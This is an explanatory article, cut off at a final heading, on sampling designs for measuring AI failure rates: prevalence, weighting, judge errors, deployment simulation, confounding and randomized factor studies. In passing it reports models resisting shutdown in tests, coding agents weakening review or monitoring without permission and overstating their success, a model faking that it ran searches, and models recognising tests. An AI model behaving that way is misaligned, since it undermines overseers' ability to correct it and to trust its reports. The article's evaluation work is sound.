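# Sampling design for measuring how an AI model's failure rate depends on an input variable

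## Two questions: how often a model fails, and how failure depends on an input

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, receives far more inputs in use than anyone could check, so evaluators test it on a sample and use the results to infer how it would perform on the rest. The sampling design is the rule that determines which inputs they test and with what probability. How reliable their inferences are depends on this rule.

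People who measure a model's failures mostly want to know either how often it fails in ordinary use or how its failure rate changes with one feature of the input, such as the length of the conversation or the strength of a conflict between the model's stated goal and what the people around it want. A sample that answers one of these questions well can be nearly useless for the other.

A failure is an output that a fixed grading rule marks as wrong, harmful or unsanctioned. The judge is the person or model that applies the rule. Deployment traffic means the inputs a model receives from users in ordinary use.

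### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of deployment traffic on which the model fails. The word comes from epidemiology, and social media companies use it for the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Facebook (2019) compared measuring prevalence to air-quality testing, which estimates the concentration of pollutants from a sample of air. In an example from Meta, Facebook's parent company, a prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content.

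Any prevalence figure needs a unit. At the image-sharing company Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, divide the views of violating items by all views, so that a post with a million views counts a million times and a post that nobody saw counts for nothing. Counting posts would give another number. The same thing happens with chatbots. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (These are features of what users write, not failures of the model, but the arithmetic is the same.)

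Prevalence is also an average. Divide the traffic into non-overlapping groups, which statisticians call strata (singular: stratum). Write s for a stratum's share of traffic and r for the failure rate within it. With k strata,

prevalence = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

A stratum with a terrible failure rate adds little to this sum if hardly any traffic falls in it.

The rates inside the sum are averages too, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more attempts. So even a single input has a failure probability, often a tiny one, and one acceptable answer does not show that it is zero.

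### The failure curve

The other question is how the failure rate depends on a feature of the input, called the causal variable, X. The failure curve, f(x), is the failure rate when X is set to x and everything else is left unchanged. In principle, an evaluator could measure it by taking every input in traffic, changing only X to x, running the model on each changed input, and having the judge mark the outputs. The share that fail is f(x). Repeating this for other values of x gives the rest of the curve.

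The rate r in the sum above describes conversations that happened to have X = x, whereas f(x) describes conversations in which somebody set X to x. The two differ if, for example, people who hold very long conversations also bring harder subjects to them. This problem is called confounding.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used this approach to measure the effects of 12 features of a model's situation. The features included whether the model's instructions gave it a goal and whether that goal clashed with what the humans wanted. The researchers built 11 test environments, most of them simulated office tasks, and drew the value of each feature at random, independently of the others.

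Conversation length is an equally realistic choice of X. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not give failure rates by conversation length with that statement.

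### An invented example with four bands

In the following invented example, conversations with a model fall into four bands by length. The table gives each band's share of traffic, its failure rate, and what two samples of 10,000 conversations would yield. For simplicity, the example has no confounding, so the failure rate in each band is also the rate an evaluator would find by setting the length.

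| Length band | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Random sample: conversations | Random sample: standard error | Equal sample: conversations | Equal sample: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 90% | 0.1% | about 9,000 | 0.03 points | 2,500 | 0.06 points |
| Second | 9% | 0.3% | about 900 | 0.18 points | 2,500 | 0.11 points |
| Third | 0.9% | 2% | about 90 | 1.5 points | 2,500 | 0.28 points |
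| Longest | 0.1% | 20% | about 10 | 13 points | 2,500 | 0.8 points |

Prevalence follows from the first two columns of numbers:

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 0.3% + 0.009 × 2% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.155%

More than half of that comes from the shortest band, even though the model fails least often there, because most conversations fall in that band. The longest band has a thousandth of the traffic but about an eighth of the failures.

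The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. If the true failure rate is p and the evaluator tests n independently drawn conversations, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The n under the root has an unwelcome consequence: halving the error takes four times as many tests.

The random sample gives every conversation in traffic the same chance of selection, so each band appears roughly in proportion to its share of traffic. The evaluator can expect about 15 or 16 failures in 10,000 conversations. Dividing the count by 10,000 gives a usable but not very precise estimate of the 0.155% prevalence, with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. Only about 10 conversations fall in the longest band, too few to estimate its failure rate usefully. The standard error of the 20% rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or nearly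 13 percentage points. With exactly 10 conversations, an evaluator would see no failures about one time in nine, and might conclude that very long conversations are safe.

If the evaluator instead samples 2,500 conversations from each band, the standard error in the longest band drops to 0.8 points, small enough to distinguish a 20% failure rate from zero or 2%. The evaluator can also see the failure rate climb from band to band. But this sample contains about 560 failures, 500 of them from the longest band, and dividing 560 by 10,000 gives 5.6%, which is 36 times the true prevalence. A sample ten times the size with the same equal split would give 5.6% again, only more precisely.

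Weighting corrects the average failure rate from a skewed sample so that it represents traffic. Each conversation's weight is its traffic probability divided by its sampling probability. The shortest band has 90% of traffic and 25% of the equal sample, so each of its conversations gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. In the longest band the weight is 0.001 / 0.25 = 0.004. After weighting, the expected 560 failures become a total of 15.5 in 10,000, or 0.155%, which is the correct prevalence. However, the weighted estimate is less precise than one from a random sample, with a standard error of about 0.06 points against 0.04. This is because most of the prevalence comes from the shortest band, where the equal sample can expect only two or three failures, each counted 3.6 times. Weighting also requires the traffic shares, so an evaluator who doesn't know how common the bands are cannot recover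 prevalence from the equal sample.

### Good for what?

So which of the two samples is better depends on the quantity being estimated. Medical researchers have argued over much the same point. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani, 2025) recounts how Rothman and others claimed in 2013 that researchers should avoid representative samples, because pooling everyone can hide an effect that separate samples (of different age groups, for example) would reveal.

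Sikorski and colleagues answer with a small model in which a treatment has a stronger effect when two other factors are high, and both factors are nearly always low in the population. A representative sample correctly shows that the average effect in that population is weak, but it contains too few people with high values to show how the effect grows. A sample with the two factors spread evenly shows the growth, but it gives the wrong population average unless the researcher knows how common the values are. Sikorski and colleagues conclude that the better sample depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate the average or show how the effect grows, and that Rothman's argument did not separate these two purposes.

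They also hold that the uneven sample is always preferable once the population distribution is known. That seems too strong, at least if applied to prevalence. In the four-band example, the evaluator knows the traffic shares exactly, and the random sample still gives a more precise estimate of prevalence.

The epidemiology paper *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* argues that, for both descriptive and causal questions, the things that change the answer should be distributed in the sample as they are in the target population, or the analyst should account for the difference. The weights above account for such a difference in conversation length. The paper reports that common practice is to require representative samples for description but not for causal questions, and it calls that rule debatable.

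A model's failure rate on a hard test set can differ greatly from its rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure rates of OpenAI's models in ChatGPT traffic with their rates on "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, harassment occurred in 63.4 of every 100,000 model turns in traffic and in 21.0% of responses on the test set, which is about 330 times as often. The ratio was over 1,200 for violent content and about 60 for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test set gave 0.0% while traffic gave 11.4 per 100,000, so no single factor converts test rates into traffic rates. OpenAI warns in its 2025 post on sensitive conversations that error rates on its deliberately hard tests "are not representative of average production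 traffic". Such tests are meant to produce enough failures for a comparison between models to show a difference.

A benchmark score can have two meanings, even when the benchmark isn't skewed towards hard cases. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark but not for the wider universe.

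### What each answer is used for

Developers can use prevalence to forecast harm in use. If the model in the example handles a million conversations a day, a prevalence of 0.155% means about 1,550 failures a day. A developer can use that figure to decide whether to release the model, how many human reviewers to hire, or whether the new version is worse than the old one. Health planners use disease prevalence in the same way. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* gives the example of type-2 diabetes, where a service needs to know how many patients to provide for.

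The forecast holds only if future traffic resembles the traffic sampled. Williams and colleagues state this condition, and list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the things that could break it. Suppose that the longest band in the example grows from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, at the expense of the shortest, perhaps because the developer has added a feature that encourages long sessions. Prevalence rises from 0.155% to 0.334%, although the model has not changed. An evaluator who knows the failure rate at each length can calculate this rise in advance. An evaluator who has only the random sample can attempt the same calculation, but the 13-point error on the longest band now adds an error of about 0.13 points to the forecast, which is nearly as large as the old prevalence. With the equal sample, that band adds an error of less than 0.01 points.

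The failure curve also helps explain why a model fails. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that resists being shut down in a test. The model might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario might be so contrived that it could have made the model do almost anything. The rate of resistance alone fits both explanations, but they predict different results if the researchers vary whether the model is under threat and hold the rest of the scenario fixed.

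Absolute rates from such experiments do not indicate prevalence. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, and they changed the environments until some appeared. They took precautions to keep this tuning from distorting the comparison between features, but consider it unclear how well even the measured effects carry over to more natural settings.

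## Estimating prevalence from random deployment traffic

A random sample gives every input in traffic the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of prevalence. This means that the share, averaged over all the samples the evaluator could have drawn, equals the true prevalence. The evaluator does not need to know which inputs are risky or how common each kind of input is.

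The drawback is the number of tests. When failures are rare, nearly every test goes to an input that the model handles well. An error of 0.01 percentage points hardly matters if the prevalence p is 5%, but it is as large as the thing being measured if p is 0.01%. So the useful figure is the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by p:

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

The evaluator can expect to find np failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures there are. A hundred failures give a relative standard error of 10% and four give 50%, however many conversations were sampled.

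Often a sample contains no failures. If the prevalence is p, the chance of this in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper confidence bound on the prevalence after n draws without a failure is therefore about 3/n. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, an evaluator can say that the prevalence is probably below 0.03%, but not that it is zero. The approximation is rough for tiny samples. For the 10 very long conversations in the four-band example, 3/n gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, so finding no failures among them is compatible with the true rate of 20%.

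| Aim | Failures expected | Conversations needed if 1 in 1,000 fails | Conversations needed if 1 in a million fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 3 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Relative standard error of 50% | 4 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| Relative standard error of 10% | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million |

These numbers are for independent draws. A hundred conversations with one user provide less information about prevalence than a hundred with different users, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

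### Forecasting failures before release

Traffic shows how a model already in use fails, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no traffic for it yet. Williams and colleagues address this with deployment simulation, in which the new model answers messages that users sent to an older one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the older model's recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
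2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of failure. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

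The first step samples individual messages, so the forecast is a rate per reply, and a long conversation is more likely to enter the sample than a short one. The new model writes only the last reply in each conversation and the older model wrote the rest, so the method could miss failures that build up over many of the new model's replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

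They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of behaviour: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine others, such as misstating what a tool had returned. They registered one set of forecasts before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set after the release, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

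Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was Challenging Prompts, the test set of past failures. The other was the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that each failure rate will equal the previous model's.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than Challenging Prompts did. Nine categories appear in both, giving 27 cases across three model changes. In 13 of these, the rate in traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it gave a rate of 0.0% for every model and so could not show any change. The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, with the simulation correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

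The simulation came closer than the previous-rate baseline to the true GPT-5.4 rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The baseline predicts no change, so it was already accurate in the many categories where GPT-5.4 failed about as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

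OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. It argues that the categories with large changes are the most important to get right, which is reasonable. But a developer learns which categories those are only after release, so the full set of 20 categories is the fairer test of a forecast.

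The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous-rate baseline was much closer, at 11.0. The gap between the simulation's forecast and the real rate is too wide to be due to chance, because 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the real rate.

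To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic. The model and the mix of conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated setting. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seemed to come from that source. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A random sample of inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast if the model runs under conditions that differ from real use.

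OpenAI has since applied the method to coding agents, models that use tools to carry out programming tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each answered the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring model rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It gave a 3 to 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. Neither model received a 4, so for each model the 3/n upper bound on the rate of 4s is about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

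### Why prompts chosen for past failures cannot be weighted back

An evaluator cannot convert a Challenging Prompts result into a prevalence using the weighting applied to the equal sample in the four-band example. The weights require each prompt's sampling probability, which nobody knows. That probability depended on whether an earlier model had failed on the prompt and on whether OpenAI had found the failure and chosen to include it.

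A more serious problem is that many inputs had no chance of being included. If the older models always handled some kind of request well, the set contains no examples of it, and a new model could start failing on such requests without changing its test score. Weighting can't correct for this because the sample contains no such requests to weight. An evaluator can deliberately draw risky inputs more often and still correct for it, provided that every input has a nonzero chance of selection and the probabilities are recorded.

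Williams and colleagues tried an indirect conversion instead. For each category, they fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) relating three earlier models' test-set rates to their rates in traffic, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in traffic. The simulation came closer to the real rate in 6 of the 9 categories. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4. A line through three points is a weak basis for a forecast, so this comparison does not rule out a better conversion. They also warn against treating the simulation's overall advantage (p = 0.047) as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

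Another advantage of real conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the items in conventional evaluations. The gap between simulated and real traffic was larger for Astra on coding tasks. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

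A model's awareness that it is being tested does not always make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they would be graded, yet heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for this awareness by assuming that behaviour is always worse in real use.

### Public conversations as a substitute for private traffic

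Most evaluators outside a company cannot sample its traffic. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

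Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the rate in traffic. They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", and the predictions are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, since the true rates spanned four orders of magnitude. But a factor of 11 is too loose for estimating how many incidents to expect or detecting a modest change between two versions of a model.

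Errors with WildChat were largest where current use has diverged most from the dataset. In the six categories most connected with agents, they were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the dataset offers little evidence about failures in long conversations.

*SWE-chat* is a growing public dataset, initially of 6,000 sessions, in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. An independent group used a language model to judge 8,600 sessions from this dataset and the group's own coding work. The group found severe cases of agents weakening a review or monitoring process without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8%.

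These measurements come from real use and don't depend on a developer's forecast, but they are not prevalences for coding agents in general. Developers with public repositories may differ from other users. One user also accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break, so a standard error that treated sessions as independent would be far too small.

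### When the judge makes mistakes

All these rates depend on a judge, and at low prevalence even a very good judge can be badly misleading. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The rate it reports is

reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.01% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million replies would contain 100 failures, of which the judge would flag 90. It would also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable replies. The reported rate would be 1,090 in a million, or about 0.11%, 11 times the true prevalence. Only 8% of the flags would be real failures. If a new version of the model failed half as often, the reported rate would drop by just 4%.

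False alarms cause nearly all of this error. Dobi and colleagues show that their contribution to the relative error is the false-positive rate divided by the prevalence. Here that is 0.1% / 0.01%, or 10, whereas missed failures change the ratio of reported to true rate by only 0.1.

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation above for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

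p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's numbers, it returns exactly 0.01%. But in practice, the evaluator does not know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set, a collection of outputs with known true labels.

For rare failures, the specificity estimate has to be very precise. If the evaluator in the example put the specificity at 99.91% instead of 99.90%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.021%, about double the truth. At 99.89%, it would be slightly negative. People would have to label about 100,000 acceptable replies to reduce the standard error of the specificity to 0.01 percentage points, which is still as large as the prevalence. Measuring sensitivity also takes a lot of labeling, because a random sample contains only one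 failure per 10,000 replies.

A remedy that takes less work is for people to check only the flagged replies, which in the example means reading 1,090 of the million. If the checkers are reliable, this removes the false alarms and leaves 90 confirmed failures. The evaluator can then divide 90 by the sensitivity to recover the original 100. This still requires an estimate of the sensitivity, but an error of a few percentage points in that estimate changes the result only slightly.

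*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction for judge errors becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Using one calibration set for several models also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Dobi and colleagues add that the correction gives inaccurate estimates if the judge errs more often on risky or widely seen content and the calibration set does not reflect this.

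*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies judges of agents that handle transactions and describes a case where the judge reported no defects. That judge had caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns known to the researchers, so the paper treats a near-zero reported rate as uninformative. If specificity is perfect, the correction leaves a reported zero at zero whatever the sensitivity, but the 3/n bound rises to 3/(n × sensitivity), which is 15/n for a judge that catches one failure in five.

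These problems limit what the deployment simulation results show. Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, and describe their rates as the outputs of fixed procedures that may be imperfect. Agreement between the forecast and observed rates therefore shows that the simulated replies resemble the real ones, as measured by the judge, but not that either rate is the true prevalence. For self-harm, the judge flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic, and a false-positive rate of 0.0037% could account for all of them. By the time of the Astra system card, every highest-severity flag OpenAI had seen outside artificial tests of the monitor had been a false positive.

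### Excluded traffic, drift and very rare failures

Selecting inputs with equal probability guarantees an unbiased estimate only for the traffic being sampled. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic. If the excluded traffic were 30% of the total and the model failed three times as often on it, a measured prevalence of 0.155% would correspond to a true prevalence of 0.248% across all traffic. A larger sample would not correct this error, because excluded inputs would still have no chance of selection.

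Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked failure rates weekly and found that, in the typical category, a single model's rate varied more over time than the rate changed from one model to the next. The opposite was true for the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation may not come entirely from shifts in what users asked. The researchers had sampled prefixes from a wide range of dates and concluded that using the most recent traffic might have been better.

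Drift makes it risky to compare one model's rate in January with another's in March. Having both models answer the same prefixes, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol, removes that source of difference. But the developer still won't know what users will ask next month, particularly if the new model can do things the old one could not.

Some failures are too rare for random sampling. According to OpenAI's summary, the limit of its experiments was about 1 in 200,000 messages. An unknown kind of failure takes more cases to detect than a known one, because an audit may overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten such kinds, they calculated that a sample of about 700,000 could rule out only new kinds with a prevalence above 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. If a single case were enough for detection,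 the 3/n rule would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. A model that handles a million conversations a day would fail this way about every ten days. The researchers suggest using stratified sampling to find such failures, with a correction for the resulting skew, but warn that this would not be enough if the failure depends on a new ability that old conversations do not elicit.

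## Setting the variable instead of observing it

In the four-band example, length itself made the model fail more often, but in real traffic, confounding can make the failure rate rise with length even if length doesn't cause failures.

Suppose that a model fails on 0.1% of easy requests and 4% of hard ones, whatever the length of the conversation. Long conversations make up 1% of traffic. Half of them contain a hard request, compared with 2% of short conversations. A million conversations would then look like this:

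| Conversations | Easy requests | Failures on easy | Hard requests | Failures on hard | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 970,200 | 970 | 19,800 | 792 | 0.18% |
| Long | 5,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 200 | 2.05% |

Long conversations fail more than 11 times as often as short ones, but making a conversation longer would not cause more failures. Difficulty confounds the comparison because it varies with length and also affects failure.

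A larger sample does not remove the problem. With 10,000 long conversations, the standard error of the 2.05% estimate is 0.14 points. A hundred times as many would reduce it to 0.014 points, but the estimate would still be 2.05%. That is the failure rate for long conversations that occur in traffic, which differs from the rate for conversations that somebody has made long.

The two rates average the same numbers with different shares. Write r(x, h) for the failure rate at length x and difficulty h. Then

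observed rate at x = sum over h of (share of h among conversations of length x) × r(x, h)

f(x) = sum over h of (share of h in all traffic) × r(x, h)

In the example, 2.48% of all conversations contain a hard request, so the failure curve f(x) is flat, at 0.9752 × 0.1% + 0.0248 × 4% = 0.197% for both lengths.

### Adjusting for measured confounders

An evaluator who has recorded the difficulty of each request can use the second formula on ordinary traffic, without changing any inputs. This is called adjustment. It gives the right answer only under some demanding assumptions:

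- The evaluator has measured everything that affects both length and failure.
- Every level of difficulty occurs at every length, since otherwise some of the r(x, h) are unknown.
- Length does not itself change the thing adjusted for. If people phrase requests more vaguely as a conversation drags on, vagueness is part of how length causes failures, and adjusting for it would hide a real effect.

Measuring the confounder roughly isn't enough either. Suppose a judge correctly labels the difficulty of 90% of easy requests and 90% of hard ones. The adjusted failure rate would be 0.86% for long conversations and 0.18% for short ones, so length would still appear to multiply the failure rate by almost five. This happens because 10% of the requests labeled easy in long conversations are really hard, compared with 0.2% in short conversations.

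### Versions of one base prompt

An evaluator who sets X doesn't need to list the confounders. The simplest way to set X is to take a base prompt and make several versions that differ only in X, for example by putting 2 or 50 earlier turns before the same final request. Because the request is the same in each version, its difficulty can't explain a difference in failure rate.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that n base prompts each have a short and a long version, and that b of them fail only when long and c only when short. The estimated effect and its standard error are

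effect = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Prompts that fail in both versions, or in neither, cancel out when one failure rate is subtracted from the other. If 100 of 1,000 base prompts fail at both lengths, 40 fail only when long, and 10 fail only when short, the estimated effect of length is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Testing the two lengths on separate sets of 1,000 prompts each would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, so matching the paired design's precision would take more than four times as many prompts.

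The result is an average over the base prompts. If those prompts are a random sample of traffic, the result estimates the failure curve for traffic, but if the evaluator wrote them, it estimates the curve for similar prompts.

### When the edit changes more than X

All of this assumes that the versions differ only in X. Length is hard to vary on its own, because lengthening an input also adds content.

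*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows how much the choice of filler matters. Each prompt contained one fact to look up, such as a secret code for "the river", surrounded by filler. Liu tested five small open models, one of them at lengths of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At 32,000 tokens, that model answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When the filler was statements in the same format as the fact, some of them giving the river a different code, the model's accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. An evaluator who had used only this last filler could have attributed errors to length when contradictions caused them.

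In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about length. They padded maths, knowledge and coding problems with essays, blank space, or masked text, which the model cannot read but still pushes the parts of the prompt further apart. Accuracy tended to fall in all three cases. With 30,000 tokens of padding, one Llama model could still recite 970 of 1,000 knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower.

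The effect varied widely, though. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score on simple sums did not fall, Gemini's score on school maths rose 6 points and Claude 3.5's score on knowledge questions fell 68 points.

Liu argues that masking is a poor way to isolate length. In the lookup task, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler readable did not lower it. This is probably because masking leaves long gaps of a kind absent from the model's training. Liu also tested one model on knowledge questions with and without about 4,000 tokens of padding. Accuracy was 59.1% with no padding, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space.

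These experiments show that "setting the length" can mean several different interventions, depending on the filler, so an evaluator should report which filler they used and preferably try more than one. For long chats, the most relevant filler is probably earlier conversation of the kind real users have. The experiments do not settle whether length alone harms reasoning, because Liu's models were small and the knowledge questions had no readable filler beyond 4,000 tokens.

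Older and smaller studies point the same way. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) padded reasoning problems with either relevant or irrelevant text, and the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell less with relevant text. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) examined why models do worse when given many items at once. Padding each item from about 136 to 326 tokens made little difference, which suggests that the number of items matters independently of length.

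Changing some variables, such as tone, requires rewriting the text, and a language model asked to change the tone may also correct the grammar. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing models that score responses, deals with this by rewriting twice. It makes a cheerful text gloomy and then cheerful again, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original. Because both texts have been rewritten, the side effects can cancel, but only if they are about the same in both directions.

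### Twelve factors at once

Paired versions become expensive when there are many variables. The values of the 12 features in the UK AI Security Institute's propensity study, which it calls factors, can be combined in about 7.4 million ways. The random draws that Järviniemi and colleagues used instead favoured some values over others:

| Factor | What varied | How often each value was drawn |
|---|---|---|
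| Goal instruction | Whether the model's instructions gave it a goal | Given in 89% |
| Goal conflict | Whether the humans' goals clashed with the model's | Present in 75% |
| Threat | Replacement, a milder threat, or none | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Oversight | Whether a human would apparently review the model's actions | Present in 25% |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose | Effective in 85% |
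| Reasoning privacy | Eight claims about who could see the model's reasoning | 5% to 25% each |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Five instructions, from encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned acts | 5% to 45% each |
| Independence instruction | Five instructions, from acting alone to consulting humans | 5% to 40% each |
| Reasoning instruction | Six ways of telling the model how to think | 5% to 30% each |
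| Filler | Much or little material irrelevant to the unsanctioned act | Much in 80% |
| Date | Eight dates | Equal |
| Reasoning tag | Eight labels for marking the model's reasoning | Equal |

The researchers call the first six factors strategic because theories of goal-seeking AI predict that they matter. The other six are for comparison.

The 11 environments came from six basic scenarios. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can discard a security alert. Not every factor applied to every environment. The spam-filtering scenario, for instance, had no goal conflict and no threat.

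Like pairing, random assignment prevents goal conflict from being systematically linked to the date, the filler or anything else in the scenario, because a random draw determines whether it is present. Each run also provides evidence on all the factors it includes, whereas changing one factor at a time would need a separate set of runs for each.

#### Odds ratios and the regression

To separate the effects, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of failure. If the failure rate is p, the odds are p / (1 − p). The model is

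odds of failure = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and each c depends on the value of one factor. Changing a factor's value multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the odds ratio. A rise from 1% to 2% has an odds ratio of about 2, and so does a rise from 33% to 50%.

The researchers prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% seems much more important than one from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 points. But a developer can't tell from an odds ratio alone how many extra failures to expect. Doubling the odds adds about 1 point to a failure rate of 1% and about 17 points to a rate of 50%.

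An evaluator needs the separate baselines even with random assignment. Suppose a factor quadruples the odds of failure in two environments, raising the failure rate from 1% to 3.9% in one and from 50% to 80% in the other. If the evaluator pools the two, the average rises from 25.5% to 41.9%, an odds ratio of only 2.1.

The regression was Bayesian, so it started with a broad range of plausible values for each effect and narrowed that range using the data. Where there were few failures, the starting assumptions still dominated, so the researchers left 6 of the 23 models out of one of their main comparisons.

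#### Uneven samples and reweighting

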